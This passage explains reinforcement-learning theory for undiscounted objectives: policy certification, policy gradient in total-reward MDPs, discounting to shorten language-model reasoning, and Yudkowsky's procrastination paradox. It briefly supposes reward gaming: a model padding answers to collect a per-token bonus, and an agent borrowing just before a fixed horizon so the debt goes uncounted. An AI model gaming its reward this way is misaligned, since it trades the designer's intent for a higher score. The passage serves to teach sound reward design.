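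Boone and Tuynman show exactly when a certificate is possible. A policy is Bellman-optimal if no action scores higher than the policy's own, where an action's score is its immediate reward plus the policy's bias at the next state. At θ = 0, the policy that settles in state 1 has biases of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. In state 2, moving scores 3 + 0 and staying scores 2 + 1, so the two actions tie. The policy that settles in state 2 has biases of −2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. In state 1, moving scores 0 + 0 and staying scores 2 − 2, so they tie again. Both policies are Bellman-optimal, but only the first is bias-optimal.

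An agent can provably certify its answer in finite time if and only if the model has a single Bellman-optimal policy. If there are several, an arbitrarily small change in the model can make a different one the only policy with the highest gain, and no finite set of observations can exclude such a change. If there is only one, it stays the best in all sufficiently similar models, and the agent can stop once its estimates are accurate enough to exclude the others. The required accuracy is proportional to the smallest margin by which the policy beats an alternative action, so halving that margin requires about four times as much data.

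The condition is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality. Asking only for the highest gain doesn't make certification easier at θ = 0, because settling in state 1 no longer has the highest gain when θ is even slightly above 0.

Boone and Tuynman are more optimistic about near-optimal policies. An agent can certify that θ is within 0.01 of 0, and either policy then loses at most 0.01 per step in the long run. This is a weak guarantee for a planner who uses overtaking, because a loss of 0.01 at every step adds up to 10,000 after a million steps.

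### When a tiny change in the policy changes the total

Even with a known model, the total reward can jump when the policy changes slightly. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* shows this with a small example. In its first state, the agent can stay or leave, and staying for ever gives a total of 0. An agent that leaves with probability 0.000001 at each step will eventually leave, so its total is −1, the same as if it left at once.

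In the second state, the agent faces the wait-or-take choice, where the two actions tie in the Bellman equation. They also tie in the Q-function, which gives the total reward from taking a given action in a given state and behaving optimally afterwards. Value iteration and Q-learning select an action with the highest Q-value, so an agent that uses them can wait for ever even if it has learned the Q-function perfectly.

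Policy-gradient methods avoid this weakness. They store the policy itself, as a probability for each action in each state, and repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected total. Neural networks usually produce these probabilities with a softmax function, which makes them all positive, although some may be tiny. The remedy is to search only among policies that give every action a positive probability.

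Under this restriction, the same states are recurrent whichever policy the agent uses. If all totals are finite, the reward in recurrent states is 0, so the total comes entirely from the transient states, which the agent eventually leaves for good. Discounted theory weights each state by how often the agent visits it, counting later visits less. Without discounting, the recurrent states would have infinite weights. The paper instead weights each transient state by its expected number of visits, which is always finite.

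In the wait-or-take state, let p be the probability of taking the reward at each step. The agent visits the state 1/p times on average and expects a reward of p per visit, so its total is p × 1/p = 1 for every positive p. In the stay-or-leave state, where p is the probability of leaving, the same calculation gives −1 for every positive p. The total therefore changes smoothly with the policy within the restricted set (here it is constant) and jumps only at p = 0.

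For policies of this kind, the paper proves that natural policy gradient, a version that adjusts for how the probabilities depend on the network's parameters, approaches the best total in the restricted set. With a constant step size, the gap after k updates is at most a constant divided by k. If no reward is negative, the best total in the restricted set equals the true optimum. If some rewards are negative, it may be lower. In the stay-or-leave state, for example, every policy in the restricted set ends with −1, although 0 is possible.

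The experiments match this. On two small grid worlds with non-negative rewards, natural policy gradient converged to the optimum. A simpler method, which keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, got closer to the optimum as that minimum fell from 0.1 to 0.01. On the four-state example, every method stopped short of the optimum, and further training could not close the gap.

The remedy guarantees that the agent eventually takes the reward, but not that it does so soon. With p = 0.000001, the agent waits a million steps on average, and its total is still 1. Training on an undiscounted objective therefore does not favor a higher p.

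### Language models

Large-scale training of language models often uses γ = 1. A model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a common method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each new token makes the text longer, so the process never returns to an earlier text. A cap on length forces every answer to end, and the only reward comes at the end, so the total reward is always finite. Its expected value is the probability of a correct answer.

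This safety depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If a designer added a bonus of 0.001 per token and capped answers at 4,096 tokens, a wrong answer of maximum length would earn about 4.1, while a correct answer of 200 tokens would earn 1.2. The cap would keep the total finite, but the model would learn to pad its answers.

Without any such bonus, a correct answer of 200 tokens and a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earn the same reward. A planner without time preference should be indifferent between them if only correctness matters, but long answers take more time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) therefore brings back a discount factor for the reasoning that precedes the final answer. If the reasoning uses K tokens, a correct answer earns γᴷ instead of 1. The paper doesn't discount the separate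 reward for correct formatting.

They prove that, among finitely many policies, a Blackwell-optimal one has the highest probability of success and, among the policies that share this probability, the shortest successful answers on average. The reason is that for γ close to 1, a policy with success probability p and average successful length L is worth about

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the length affects the value less and less, so it only breaks ties. The same preference for early rewards makes Blackwell optimality unattractive to a planner without time preference, but it is useful here because each token uses compute.

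If γ is too low, discounting stops being just a tie-break and starts trading accuracy for shorter answers. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time with 500 reasoning tokens, and another is right 79% of the time with 200. The second has the higher discounted return unless γ is above about 0.99996. Even at γ = 0.9999, training would favor the second policy and lose a percentage point of accuracy.

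Ayoub and colleagues trained several language models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. Accuracy below is the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
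| MATH (competition problems) | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | Phi-4 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, while accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The seemingly large rise on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two extra problems out of 30. For each model, Ayoub and colleagues reported the γ that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. The table therefore shows that a suitable γ existed, but it doesn't show that every γ near 1 would have worked. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lowering γ kept shortening answers but eventually reduced accuracy.

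In theory, a single γ close enough to 1 works for any finite set of questions, because the designer can take the highest threshold among them. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues recommend lowering γ until accuracy in training starts to fall. When they discounted the whole answer instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags the checking program needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

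### Specifying a task that has no best policy

No training method can find the best policy if none exists. For example, if stopping at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, stopping later always gives more. The designer then has to ask for something other than the highest total, such as a total within some tolerance of the supremum, the best plan for a fixed number of steps, or the best plan after capping the rewards. The double-or-quit game, in which each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.2, shows how these alternatives behave when the value is infinite.

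| Specification | Growing prize, 1 − 1/t | Double-or-quit |
|---|---|---|
| Total within 0.01 of the best | Stop at any fixed step from 100 on | Not defined, because the best total is infinite |
| Best plan for at most N steps or bets | Stop at step N | Bet N times, then quit |
| Best plan after capping the reward | With a cap of 0.99, stop at any fixed step from 100 on | With a cap of 1,024 times the stake, quit after ten wins |

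Near-optimality works well for the growing prize, as long as the tolerance applies to the whole plan. If the designer instead lets the agent take any action that loses less than 0.01, the agent can wait for ever, because waiting loses nothing at any single step.

With finitely many actions, a fixed horizon N always produces a best plan, but that plan depends on N. With N = 50, the best plan leaves the double-or-quit player with less than one chance in a hundred billion of ending with anything. A known last date also encourages the agent to exploit it, as when a player borrows just before the horizon so that the debt isn't counted.

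The last date must also stay fixed. A controller that replans at every step, as in model predictive control, moves its horizon forward each time. If it always plans 100 steps ahead, its best plan at step n is to stop at step n + 100. At step n + 1, its best plan is to stop at step n + 101, so it never stops.

Capping the rewards helps only if the agent can reach the cap. The growing prize never exceeds 1, for example, but it has no best plan. If every prize above 0.99 counts as 0.99, stopping at step 100 is optimal. But waiting still attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at every step, so an agent that follows the equation may wait for ever, as in the wait-or-take problem. In double-or-quit, a cap can make quitting after ten wins optimal, but the player still goes broke more than 99% of the time. The capped problem has an optimal plan, but it is probably not the problem the designer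 meant to specify.

### The procrastination paradox

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described an agent that has to press a button at some time and doesn't care when. The agent acts only when it can prove that its action leads to the button being pressed, and its later selves follow the same rule.

Today the agent considers waiting. Tomorrow's self will either press the button or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that someone presses the button later. If today's agent trusts its later self's proofs, it can conclude that someone will press the button either way, so waiting today is safe. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

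The button problem has the same rewards as the wait-or-take problem, so it has optimal plans. Its paradox therefore has a different cause from the failure in the growing prize, which comes from the lack of an optimal plan. An agent that knew its own future behaviour perfectly would have no trouble with the button, but it would still have no best plan for the growing prize.

The agent goes wrong by trusting its own proofs. Each self relies on a proof by the next, and no proof in the chain depends on anyone actually pressing the button. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gives a more general reason to be suspicious of this trust. If a formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it, then the system can prove every statement, including false ones.

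The wait-or-take planner fails without making any such inference, because it never checks whether it will collect the value of waiting. Yudkowsky's agent does predict what its later selves will do, but its argument is circular. A fixed deadline solves both problems. If the agent must press the button by step 100, then at step 99 it can work out what happens next from the rule, without trusting anyone's proof, and it can do the same at every earlier step.
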